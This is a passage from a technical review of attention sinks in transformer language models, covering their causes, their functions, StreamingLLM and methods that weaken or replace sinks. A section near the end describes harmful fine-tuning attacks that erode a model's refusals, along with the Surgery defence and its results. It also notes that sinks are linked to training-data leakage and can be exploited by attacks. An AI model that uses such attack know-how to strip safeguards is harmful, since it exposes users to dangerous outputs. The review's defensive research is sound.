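| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 |

In Llama, the sink almost vanished, while tokens' attention to themselves and to the previous token barely changed. The freed attention spread widely instead of moving to a new sink. In Pythia and GPT-2, the sink remained.

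Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama-3 uses full RoPE and normalises by the root mean square, while the other two use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in size and training data, and Li used only eight text sequences. The intervention also raised the models' average prediction loss from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, so none of them was working normally afterwards. Holding three random channels fixed raised the loss by at most 0.18.

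Other interventions on these models give somewhat different results. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues weakened the sink by a third when they zeroed the key weights for three massive channels. The results may differ because Li removed the large values before normalisation, which shrinks the divisor and enlarges the remaining entries, and these might be enough to sustain the sink. Zeroing the key weights leaves the large divisor in place. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues saw a modest drop when they removed the leading channels partway through training, whereas Li saw a modest rise in the finished model. Neither change resembles the collapse in Llama-3.

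Removing a component from a finished model shows whether that model relies on it. It can't show whether a model trained without the component would find another way to form a sink. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the normalisation in their 7-billion-parameter models before training. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
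|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but on the input side only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

An extra normalisation after each block limits how much that block can add to the residual stream. Dynamic tanh squashes each entry separately, so one huge entry can't shrink the others. All three alternatives have far smaller activations than the standard model and about as many sinks or more, although only one, with a largest activation of 92, falls below the usual cut-off of 100 for massive activations. This is strong evidence that training can produce sinks without massive activations.

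According to McClendon and colleagues, *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so it receives a large gradient during training. Normalisation divides that gradient by the root mean square of the sink's vector, so a large vector keeps the gradient small. Reducing the gradient another way shrank massive activations but did not remove the sinks. On this account, sinks promote the growth of massive activations, whereas the usual explanation is that massive activations cause sinks.

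Massive activations can also exist without many sinks. Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict only tokens with at least about 1,000 tokens before them. Its largest activation reached 38,470, ten times the standard model's, but only 13.0% of its heads had a sink.

Sinks can also form without the amplifier in the feed-forward block. When Sun and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block with another attention layer, 73.9% of heads still had a sink. The largest activation was only 637, because it built up gradually over several layers instead of jumping in one block. Massive activations are best seen as one way to produce a sink. Llama-3-8B relies heavily on them once trained, but a model trained under different conditions can form sinks without them.

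### With and without a BOS token

A sink can form without a BOS token. Gu and colleagues left BOS out when they tested their small models, and the first token still became a sink. When Ran-Milo and colleagues erased the first token's embedding in GPT-2, the sink barely changed, because the sink depends on the position vector.

Llama-2 was trained with BOS but also forms attention sinks when another token comes first. In tests on random tokens without BOS, 90.1% of its heads still had a sink. When Sun and colleagues tested its vocabulary, all but 113 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations in first position. This is unsurprising, because most of its training chunks began with a token other than BOS, so the model had to learn to use whichever token came first as the sink.

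A model that always saw BOS at the start of its training texts could tie the sink to the BOS embedding, since no other token ever occupied the first position. If someone then ran the model without BOS, the mask would still prevent the new first token from attending to other tokens, but the early layers might not turn it towards the trigger direction. The sink could then weaken or move to a delimiter, and later layers would receive attention outputs unlike those in training. The results for Llama-2 and GPT-2 don't rule this out, because neither model relied on a fixed token in first position. It is therefore safer to run a model with the same start marker used in training.

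## What attention sinks do for the model

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, estimate that the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, puts almost 80% of its attention on the BOS token in a typical prompt. The researchers infer that this pattern must be useful because models learn it in training without developers building it in, although training can also produce useless side effects. Possible explanations are that a sink lets a head do nothing, stops tokens from becoming too alike, or carries information for later layers.

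### Heads that do nothing

An attention head always has to attend to some token, so to add almost nothing, it must attend to one with a short value vector. Researchers described a similar "no-op" (no-operation) pattern in 2019 in BERT, an older transformer. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) states that if a sink receives all of a head's attention, the head's output equals the sink's value vector, so the output is zero only if that vector is zero.

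In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) reproduced this behaviour with a toy task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each text starts with a BOS token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is chosen at random, according to how often each character follows the current one in Shakespeare. When the current character is "t", "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the one before the current character, so "at" is followed by "a".

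A model needs attention only after these three trigger characters, because everywhere else the current character is enough to predict the next one. Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer. At the triggers, the head attended to the previous character. At all other characters, it attended mostly to BOS, which had the shortest value vector. When they zeroed the attention output, copying became worse than random guessing, but the other predictions did not change. They call the head active at the triggers and dormant elsewhere.

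They also explain why training pushes the pattern to an extreme. In a simplified version of the model, the scores for the next character after a non-trigger are

log p + (e^α β + c) / (e^α + M)

Here p holds the correct probabilities, which the feed-forward block already supplies. α is the attention score of BOS, with all other scores set to 0, and β is the value vector of BOS. M is the number of other tokens and c is the sum of their value vectors. The fraction can only make a correct prediction worse, so training reduces it by raising α and shrinking β. With 50 other tokens, their share of the attention falls from 98% when α is 0 to 0.6% when α is 9.

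The two changes reinforce each other. A long β does more harm when BOS receives more weight, so training shrinks β. A shorter β then makes it less harmful to give BOS more weight. Guo and colleagues prove that if β is harmless and fixed, α grows as ½ log t with training time t, so e^α grows as √t. In their one-layer model, the prediction error was close to its minimum after 1,000 steps, but the sink kept getting stronger until about step 100,000.

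The formula also allows a solution without a strong sink, in which β exactly cancels c. This solution requires c to be the same in every text, as the proof assumes. In ordinary text c varies, so no fixed β could cancel it every time, whereas a large α works for any c.

### Dormant heads in real models

Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7B that contributes little on text where it has an attention sink. Head 25 in layer 16 (counting from 0) attends to the first token on Wikipedia text but has varied attention patterns on GitHub code. Setting its output to zero made predictions much worse on code and hardly affected them on Wikipedia. This is better evidence than the attention pattern alone because it measures the head's effect on predictions. Guo and colleagues chose this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret, but they report that many others also depend on the type of text.

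Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that works almost like an if-else statement. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example, BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

The training of OLMo-7B also fits the reinforcement theory. Its developers published checkpoints from throughout training, and Guo and colleagues used them to follow layer 24 on the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." Early in training, the first token and the full stops together came to receive at least 90% of the attention. Then, between steps 10,000 and 100,000, their value vectors became much smaller than those of other tokens, while the gap between their attention scores and those of other tokens kept growing. The timing matches the theory, but a single prompt can't show that one change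 caused the other.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, for tasks in which a model must act at a trigger and do nothing elsewhere, softmax attention has to form a sink, however the model is trained. Attention based on the ReLU function, which can output zero, can solve them without a sink. How far the result extends to language models depends on how many of their attention heads perform such tasks, and some heads in Llama and Gemma do.

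### Slowing the mixing of tokens

Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing can make the tokens' vectors too similar. Lee compares this to dabs of paint that form swirls at first and end up as a single colour.

Suppose three tokens hold the numbers 0, 8 and 16, and each layer replaces every number with the average of itself and all earlier ones. After one layer the numbers are 0, 4 and 8. After two they are 0, 2 and 4, and after three they are 0, 1 and 2. The gap between the last two tokens halves each time. A real transformer adds the attention output to the old vector instead of replacing it, which slows this convergence. If the second and third tokens then attend only to a sink with a value of 0, the layer adds nothing to them and they stay at 8 and 16.

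Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models with long contexts need sinks for this reason. They measure mixing by how strongly a small change to the input vector of token i affects the final vector of token j, and derive an upper limit:

‖∂xⱼ / ∂xᵢ‖ ≤ Cᴸ Σ (ā₁ ā₂ … ā_L)

L is the number of layers, and C limits how much any one layer can enlarge a change. The sum covers every route from i to j through the layers. Each ā is the attention weight on one step of a route, summed over all heads, plus a small term if the step stays at the same position. A two-step route with weights of 0.3 and 0.3 contributes 0.09, but only 0.0009 if a sink reduces both weights to 0.03.

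This is only an upper limit on the effect, and the derivation treats the attention weights as fixed even though changing the input would also change them. Barbero and colleagues therefore tested the idea on Gemma 7B. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare, which left the number of tokens the same. The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the BOS token than with it. In another test, they asked the model to add up longer and longer lists of numbers. The final token vectors stayed further from their average when the prompt included BOS, and the difference grew with the length of the list.

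Removing BOS can also make a model's predictions worse. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters, some of them always with BOS in first position. When they left BOS out of the input to one of these, the share of heads with a sink fell from 90.84% to 0.05%, but the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed BOS had sinks in about 65% of its heads and a normal loss, with or without BOS in the input. If Gemma depends on BOS as much as the first model does, some of the extra spread in the Shakespeare test may arise because Gemma no longer works properly without it.

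### Model size, depth and context length

The over-mixing account predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training several small models on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length. The model trained on 128-token contexts had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer contexts had many more, although all the models predicted text about equally well. The no-operation account can also explain this result, because in a longer text, a head with nothing relevant to attend to has more irrelevant tokens to avoid.

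The comparison of model sizes used three versions of Llama 3.1 and the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. A head counted as having a sink only if the BOS token received more than 80% of its attention on average.

| Llama 3.1 model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The share rises with size, as the account predicts. But the number of layers, the number of heads and the width of the model increase together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth. The formula also sums attention weights over heads, so the number of active heads matters more than their share. If every head without a strong sink counts as active, the 8B and 70B models each have about 17 active heads per layer and the 405B model has about 28. By this rough count, the deeper models do not have fewer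 heads mixing tokens in each layer.

Very small models can also have strong sinks. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) trained eight-layer models with about a million parameters on sequences of about 96 tokens. The models put roughly a third of their attention on the first token, though the share varied from 8.9% to 45.5% between training runs. A sink therefore doesn't require great depth or a long context, even if both make sinks more common.

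### Sinks that mark or store information

The causal mask prevents a BOS token from holding a summary of the prompt, but the token can still act as a marker. If its value vector is not close to zero and only some tokens attend to it, those tokens all have a similar vector added to them, which later layers could detect.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, call this process "catch, tag, release" and illustrate it with a small task. The model reads a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in it and has to average the numbers after the separator. For the list 7, 1, separator, 4, 8, the correct answer is 6. A two-layer transformer can solve the task in three steps:

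1. In the first layer, 4 and 8 attend almost entirely to the separator, which makes it a sink.
2. The separator's value vector adds a large number, the tag, to one channel of both tokens. The 7 and the 1 come before the separator, so they get no tag.
3. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to the tagged tokens and averages them.

Their theorem shows that a model with suitable weights can solve the task this way, but not that training must find those weights. They looked for the mechanism in a real model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs were grouped by which sink each token attended to. The same grouping was visible in layer 17. This shows that the tags last, but not that later layers use them, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream persists by default.

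They also compressed Phi-3 Medium to half its weights with three different methods, two of which removed some of the sinks. On a multiple-choice test, the three compressed models scored about the same when the prompt contained no worked examples. As the number of examples grew to five, the model that kept its sinks began to outscore the other two. Tags might help a model tell the examples apart, which would explain the result. But the methods remove different weights throughout the network, so other damage could also explain it.

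*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* describes a clearer case of a sink that carries content. In a two-layer model trained to send information from one token to all the others, the first layer made the source token a sink, but the token's value vector was still as long as those of ordinary content tokens.

Attention to sinks can also help predict when a model's answer is false. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trains a classifier only on the average attention that sinks receive. The classifier relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors, so some sinks have outputs far from zero. Because those vectors aren't part of its input, though, the classifier's success doesn't reveal what information the sinks hold.

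*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can use information placed in its sink. In one layer, the BOS token was allowed to attend to the whole prompt while the model read it. The weights and every other token's mask stayed the same. Four vision-language models then averaged 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher accuracy than with the same step-by-step prompting alone, but these gains are about as large as the standard deviations in the results. The change also weakened the sink and moved attention to the prompt, which might have helped even if the models used no summary stored in the BOS token. If they did use one, the intervention put it there, because an unmodified BOS token can't contain a summary of the prompt.

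Sinks at later positions can hold information about the text before them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* reports such sinks in 11 model families. They mostly arise in the middle layers, last for a varying number of layers and attract less attention than the BOS token does. Zhang, Khan and Papyan suggest that tagging explains these later sinks, while the first token mainly acts as a bias or switches heads off.

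*What Are You Sinking?* (Ruscio et al., 2025) proposes another function for sinks, which is to act as reference points that give the model a stable coordinate system for its token vectors. A reference point only has to stay constant, so even a BOS token that carries no information about the text could serve as one.

### Measurements that separate the accounts

The no-operation and over-mixing accounts are compatible. A head that attends to a token with a small value vector outputs little and takes in little from other tokens, so many such heads together slow mixing across the network. The idea that a sink stores content conflicts with both accounts, at least within the same head. But different heads compute values with different matrices, so the same token could have a value vector near zero in one head and carry a tag in another.

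| Account | Sink's value vector | If its value is set to zero | Sinks should increase when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-operation | close to zero | little change | fewer tokens are worth reading |
| Over-mixing | close to zero | little change | the model is deeper or the context longer |
| Tag or storage | ordinary length | worse predictions | later layers need the tag or content |

How much a token contributes to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of length 0.1, while another token has a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 2. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the other token one of length 0.2, so the sink gets nine times as much attention but contributes less than half as much. Guo and colleagues rightly measure the value after the head's output matrix, because the head adds these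 transformed values, weighted by attention, to the residual stream.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that deleting the sink's contribution, by setting the first token's value to zero in every head, caused only a negligible drop in performance in two models with standard attention. When only the heads that gave this token more than 75% of their attention were changed, performance stayed about the same or improved slightly. This is strong evidence that the first token contributes almost nothing to the output of these heads. The test can't distinguish the no-operation account from the over-mixing account, because the attention weights stay the same and the sink still keeps attention away from other tokens.

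An experiment by Rizwan and colleagues helps to separate the no-operation account from the over-mixing account. They trained the same architecture on the same data with two different objectives. When the model had to make a prediction at every position, it put 31.6% of its attention on the first token. When it only had to answer one question about the sequence, that fell to 4.9%, and it retrieved facts equally well. The second objective reduced the number of positions where the model had to produce an output with nothing useful to read. The depth and the length of the text stayed the same, so the risk of over-mixing should have been similar. The result favours the no-operation account, but the models were tiny and varied a lot between runs.

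Sun and colleagues saw a drop in sinks when they trained a much larger model to predict only tokens far into a text. This also suggests that preventing over-mixing is not the main purpose of sinks. If it were, a model trained only on predictions from long contexts should need them more.

Setting the value to zero is a less decisive test for sinks at later positions. Performance could drop because the sink stored information about the text, or only because later layers rely on a constant tag. Researchers could tell these apart by replacing the sink's value with its average over many texts, which would keep a constant tag but remove anything specific to the text. The model's predictions should then get worse only if the sink stored information about the text.

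## Altering sinks in a trained model

Engineers can change a trained model's attention sinks without changing its architecture, for example by choosing which tokens stay in the cache or by editing the first token's vectors. Some of these changes make the model more useful, and all of them help show how much it depends on its sinks.

### Generating text beyond the context window

A chatbot that runs all day eventually needs to discard part of its KV cache. One simple method, a sliding window, keeps the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that this fails abruptly once the first tokens drop out of the cache. With a window of 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. Its perplexity was only 5.40 when the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. The content of the four tokens hardly matters, since replacing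 them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

Deleting a sink from a trained model causes failure because the softmax function rescales the remaining attention weights. If the sink has weight a, deleting it removes its term from the denominator and multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − a), which is a factor of ten for a sink with 90% of the attention. A head that used to add almost nothing, because the sink's value vector is short, now adds a vector about ten times as long. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training.

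The remaining tokens can't easily become sinks. A first token becomes a sink because it can attend only to itself, but the model computed the remaining tokens' keys and values while earlier tokens were present. Recomputing the whole window for each new token puts the oldest remaining token in the first position, which restores good predictions but is slow. StreamingLLM, the method Xiao and colleagues propose, keeps the original sinks in the cache and generates each token up to 22.2 times faster than recomputation.

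StreamingLLM also renumbers the tokens. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, and the model is processing token 9, these eight tokens get positions 0 to 7. StreamingLLM stores the keys before RoPE rotates them, then applies the rotation for their new positions at each step. Distances between tokens therefore never exceed the size of the cache, however long the text is. Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens in models from four families.

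The damage from losing the first tokens varies widely between models, as these perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books show:

| Model | Cache size | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

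In Xiao and colleagues' results, only Llama-2 clearly needs more than one initial token, perhaps because the first token in its training chunks was mostly random. They nevertheless conclude that models generally need about four.

Perplexity can stay stable even when the model no longer has access to the whole text. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) points out that StreamingLLM discards everything between the first tokens and the recent window, regardless of content. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect by asking a version of Llama-2-7B about earlier lines in a long text. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, it answered 75.3% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back and none when it was 2,300 tokens back.

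A larger cache moves this limit but doesn't ensure that the model uses everything in it. With a 16,384-token cache, accuracy was 77.7% at a distance of 460 tokens and 28.5% at 13,800, although the answer was in the cache both times.

The loss also matters for ordinary documents. On NarrativeQA, a test with questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 11.6 using StreamingLLM with four initial and 3,496 recent tokens. It scored 18.7 when the input was cut to the first and last 1,750 tokens. StreamingLLM reached 18.2 when it kept the first 1,750 tokens instead of only four. StreamingLLM therefore suits long conversations about recent matters, but not summarizing a long report.

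### Repeated words and unwanted sinks

A model can also fail because it forms too many sinks. Some models, when asked to repeat one word many times, start correctly and then drift into unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace this to the circuit that normally identifies the first token.

In the first attention layer of Llama-2-7B, a token's query matches its own key poorly, so the heads attend more to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, which gives it a recognisable output. In a long run of the same token, nearly all the tokens a late copy can attend to are copies with the same value vector, so its output is almost the same as that of the token on its own.

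The words before the run make a difference at first, but their influence shrinks. Suppose k earlier tokens have scores at most Δ above those of the n copies. Their combined share of the attention is then at most

k e^Δ / (k e^Δ + n)

With five earlier tokens and a lead of 3, this is about 91% after 10 copies, 9% after 1,000 and 2% after 4,000. Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the last copy's final vector approaches the vector the token would have alone. The proof covers any position encoding, such as RoPE, that affects only queries and keys and has bounded effects.

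Once a repeated token looks like a first token, the next part of the circuit gives it massive activations, as it does for a real first token. Yona and colleagues found one or two neurons that do this in each of four models. One of the two in Llama-2-7B is neuron 7890, which Li and colleagues also identified as a super neuron. Setting these neurons to zero sharply reduced the large vectors of both the BOS token and the repeated tokens, which is good evidence that the same neurons produce both.

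This happens only in long runs, of about 450 copies in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. The explanation is incomplete, because some words, including "dust", produced no sinks in Llama-2 however often they were repeated. Yona and colleagues also found the first layer's exact behaviour only in Llama-2, although the other models have counterparts to the later neurons.

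Their repair prevents new sinks but preserves the normal one. As the model reads the prompt, the patch records the sink neuron's activation at the second token, where no sink normally forms. It copies this value to all later positions, including those of newly generated tokens. The first token keeps its own activation.

The patch had little effect on scores on five standard benchmarks. The average rose by 0.2 points in Llama-2-7B and fell by 0.3 in Llama-1-7B. In Mistral-7B it fell by 0.7, with a lower score on every benchmark, so the patch may slightly reduce that model's performance. The only evidence that the patch stops the drifting is sample outputs, so its success rate is unknown. The patch also doesn't stop the vectors of repeated tokens from becoming alike, so a model may still miscount the copies.

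Researchers have linked the repeated-token failure to the leakage of training data, but how sinks would cause a leak remains unclear.

### Weakening the normal sink

Removing a sink from the cache damages a model, but a milder change might help. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's nearly constant vector makes attention too rigid. They find that the massive activation first appears at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and at layer 2 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-4B, the layer was the same for questions, mathematics and ordinary prose, and for inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

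WeMask changes what later attention layers receive from the first token. The normalisation before each layer multiplies every dimension by a learned weight. WeMask selects the dimensions with the largest weights and sets them to zero in the first token's input to attention, leaving the other tokens unchanged. At a mask rate of 0.1, it zeroes a tenth of the dimensions.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and tested it on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They applied the mask either during testing alone or during both fine-tuning and testing.

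| Share of dimensions masked | Average score, mask only in testing | Average score, mask also in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | – |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

Partial masking raises the score by about half a point. The score ranges come from repeated tests of a model, so they don't show whether the score would vary by as much between fine-tuning runs.

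Full masking has a much clearer effect. It sets the first token's input to zero, so the token's key matches all queries equally well. Shi and colleagues conclude that the sink carries something useful and should be weakened rather than eliminated. However, the score falls by 26.5 points if the model can't adapt during fine-tuning, but by only 2.2 if it can. Most of the drop therefore comes from the existing weights' dependence on the sink, and is weak evidence about whether a model inherently needs one.

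The choice of which dimensions to mask also matters. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, Qwen3-4B scored 80.3% without a mask and up to 81.0% with WeMask. Masking the dimensions with the largest activations reduced accuracy to 49.2%, no better than guessing. Masking random dimensions gave 56.0%, probably because a random mask sometimes includes a massive activation. WeMask seems to work because it mostly leaves those few values unchanged.

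For mathematics and safety tests, Shi and colleagues applied the mask in only one layer, because changes in many layers might disrupt precise intermediate steps. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 20.3% to as much as 22.1%. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, the best setting raised the score by 0.7 points, less than the variation between tests, and full masking lowered it by 4.7 points.

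XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, was an exception. The score rose from 66.2% without masking to 74.0% at a masking rate of 0.7 and 79.8% with full masking. So even full masking can help on a particular task if it is limited to one layer.

The benefit did not carry over to every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking only during testing lowered all five benchmark scores, by 0.3 points on average. Masking during both fine-tuning and testing raised the average by 0.4 points. The evidence for using WeMask without fine-tuning is weak.

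### Moving attention to the prompt

Weakening a sink frees attention, but the freed attention helps only if it goes to something useful. Zhu and colleagues compared three methods that try to do this without retraining. ZeroTuning rescales the attention that each head gives to the first token. SinkTrack adds information about the context to that token's vector. BOS Summary, their own method, lets the first token attend to the whole prompt in one layer.

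They tested the methods on models that process images and text, and on two models with text alone. Every method used the same instruction to reason step by step. The scores are average accuracy over four benchmarks, except that one text benchmark measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model and input | Step-by-step prompt only | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
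| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 72.6 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 77.3 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, images | 67.0 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, images | 72.7 | 71.5 | 71.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 56.2 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 68.0 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 70.8 |

BOS Summary has the highest average in every row, while the other two methods made three of the four image models worse. ZeroTuning's result is odd because its possible settings included a scaling factor of 1, which should leave the model unchanged. Zhu and colleagues chose the setting using a tenth of each benchmark, which may have been too small a sample to identify the best one. They chose the layer for BOS Summary the same way, so applying the method to a new task requires some labelled examples.

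The largest gain, in Llama-3.1-8B, partly recovers accuracy lost to the step-by-step prompt. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, the model scored 83.3% when asked directly, 78.6% when told to reason step by step and 84.0% with BOS Summary added. The gain over asking directly was only 0.7 points.

Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the altered token carries information about its prompt. They took the token's vector from each of 500 prompts and looked for the prompt, among the 500, whose average token vector matched it best. At the best layer, they found the right prompt 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL and 97% of the time in Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

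In the Gemma models with images, most of the attention freed from the first token went to the image. In Qwen3-VL, almost all of it went to the question and instructions.

But the size of this shift does not predict the gain in accuracy. Attention to the first token fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL and by only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, yet Llama improved more. The summary itself may therefore matter more than the freed attention in some models. The mask alone may also have only a small effect. Zhu and colleagues note that OutRo, a related method for video and sound, combines a similar mask change with other steps, and that its developers found only marginal gains from the mask change alone.

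A weaker sink also doesn't guarantee that a model uses its context more evenly. Rizwan and colleagues found that attention to the first token, the size of the largest activations and the effect of a fact's position changed independently in their tiny models. This is a good reason to measure retrieval directly instead of inferring it from attention.

### Limiting damage from harmful fine-tuning

Attention sinks also have uses in AI safety. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and even a small share of harmful examples in that data can weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to the sink to limit this damage.

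They start with harmful requests and pair each one with either a harmful answer or a refusal. For each head h, they measure the average attention that other tokens give to the sink, and take the difference between the two kinds of text:

dₕ = αₕ(harmful answers) − αₕ(refusals)

Liu and colleagues call dₕ the sink divergence. Before the defence is applied, it is positive in about half of the heads. When the team raised the share of harmful training examples from 0 to 50%, the number of heads with a positive divergence in one fine-tuned model rose from 553 to 580, and the model produced more harmful answers. The increase in the number of heads is small, and the two changes could have a common cause.

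Disabling the heads in each group should be a better test of whether they cause the harm, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. One passage states that disabling positive heads makes the model less harmful, and another states the opposite.

The defence, called Surgery, adds a penalty to the normal training loss:

loss = f(w) + (λ/H) Σ max(0, dₕ)

Here f(w) is the usual loss on the customer's data, H is the number of heads and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A head that gives the sink 0.60 of its attention on harmful answers and 0.55 on refusals contributes 0.05 to the sum. If the values are swapped, it contributes nothing. Training therefore pushes each head to attend to the sink at least as much on refusals as on harmful answers. After training with the penalty, more than 96% of heads had shifted in the intended direction.

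Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. The table gives the share of harmful replies to new malicious requests, followed by accuracy in mathematics. The middle column shows whichever of six other defences had the lowest share of harmful replies.

| Model | No defence | Best other defence | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
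| Llama-3-8B | 27.6% / 64.7% | 14.8% / 69.5% | 8.9% / 68.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.3% / 77.0% | 9.5% / 80.4% | 8.2% / 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% / 90.7% | 17.2% / 90.8% | 11.3% / 89.7% |

Surgery gave the fewest harmful replies in all three models. In Gemma the advantage was small, and accuracy was 3.3 points lower than with the best other defence. Surgery required modest extra computation, with a run taking 0.24 hours instead of 0.19 and using about 5% more graphics memory.

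Surgery also helped when the customer's data contained no harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning on such data, Llama-3-8B gave harmful replies to 15.1% of malicious requests, compared with 5.5% after fine-tuning with Surgery. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, Surgery reduced the rate on two other sets of malicious requests from 28.8% to 9.5% and from 30.9% to 13.0%.

A company using Surgery needs its own collection of harmful answers and refusals. Liu and colleagues varied the questions in these tests, but they took both this collection and the attacker's examples from the same dataset. An attacker with a different kind of harmful data might be harder to stop.

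The results also depend on the training settings. In Qwen2.5-14B, increasing λ from 300 to 500 doubled the share of harmful replies, to 22.2%. With a learning rate ten times higher than normal, Llama-3-8B gave 23.3% harmful replies and solved only 6.2% of the mathematics problems. Most other defences also failed at that learning rate, but one, AsFT, kept 71.7% accuracy with 19.3% harmful replies.

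Sinks can be a weakness as well as a defence, and researchers have already demonstrated attacks that exploit them.

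## Architectures that replace or remove the sink

Developers can also remove the need for a sink before they train a model by changing the softmax, scaling down the output of attention heads, or replacing most attention layers with a different kind of layer.

### Adding a constant to the softmax

The smallest change adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) credits this "off-by-one" version to Miller (2023):

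aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

Here sᵢⱼ is the scaled score that the query at position i gives to token j. Suppose a query gives each of 1,000 tokens a score of −10. Standard softmax gives each token 0.1%, for a total of 100%. The exponentials sum to 0.045, so adding 1 to the denominator reduces the total weight to 0.045 / 1.045, or about 4%. A good match loses very little weight, because a single token with a score of 5 would still get 99%.

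The added 1 works like an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. Because this score is fixed, a head needs lower scores to stay inactive in a longer text. With 100,000 scores of −10, for example, the exponentials sum to 4.5 and their total weight rises to 82%.

OpenAI's open models replace the 1 in the denominator of Miller's formula with exp(b), where b is a number that each attention head learns in training. Setting b = 0 gives Miller's formula. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this as "a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax". According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the software appends b to the list of scores, applies ordinary softmax, and discards b's share without rescaling the other weights.

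*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the result is the same as multiplying all the ordinary attention weights by one number:

g = σ(log Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

In the example with 1,000 tokens, the logarithm is about −3.1, so with b = 0 the multiplier g is again about 4%. Although b is the same for every input, g varies with the input because it depends on the scores. *Affine-Scaled Attention* argues that the fixed b limits how well a model can adapt g to the context, but the real limit is that a head can't give a token a high score and still output almost nothing.

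### Why the first token can remain a sink

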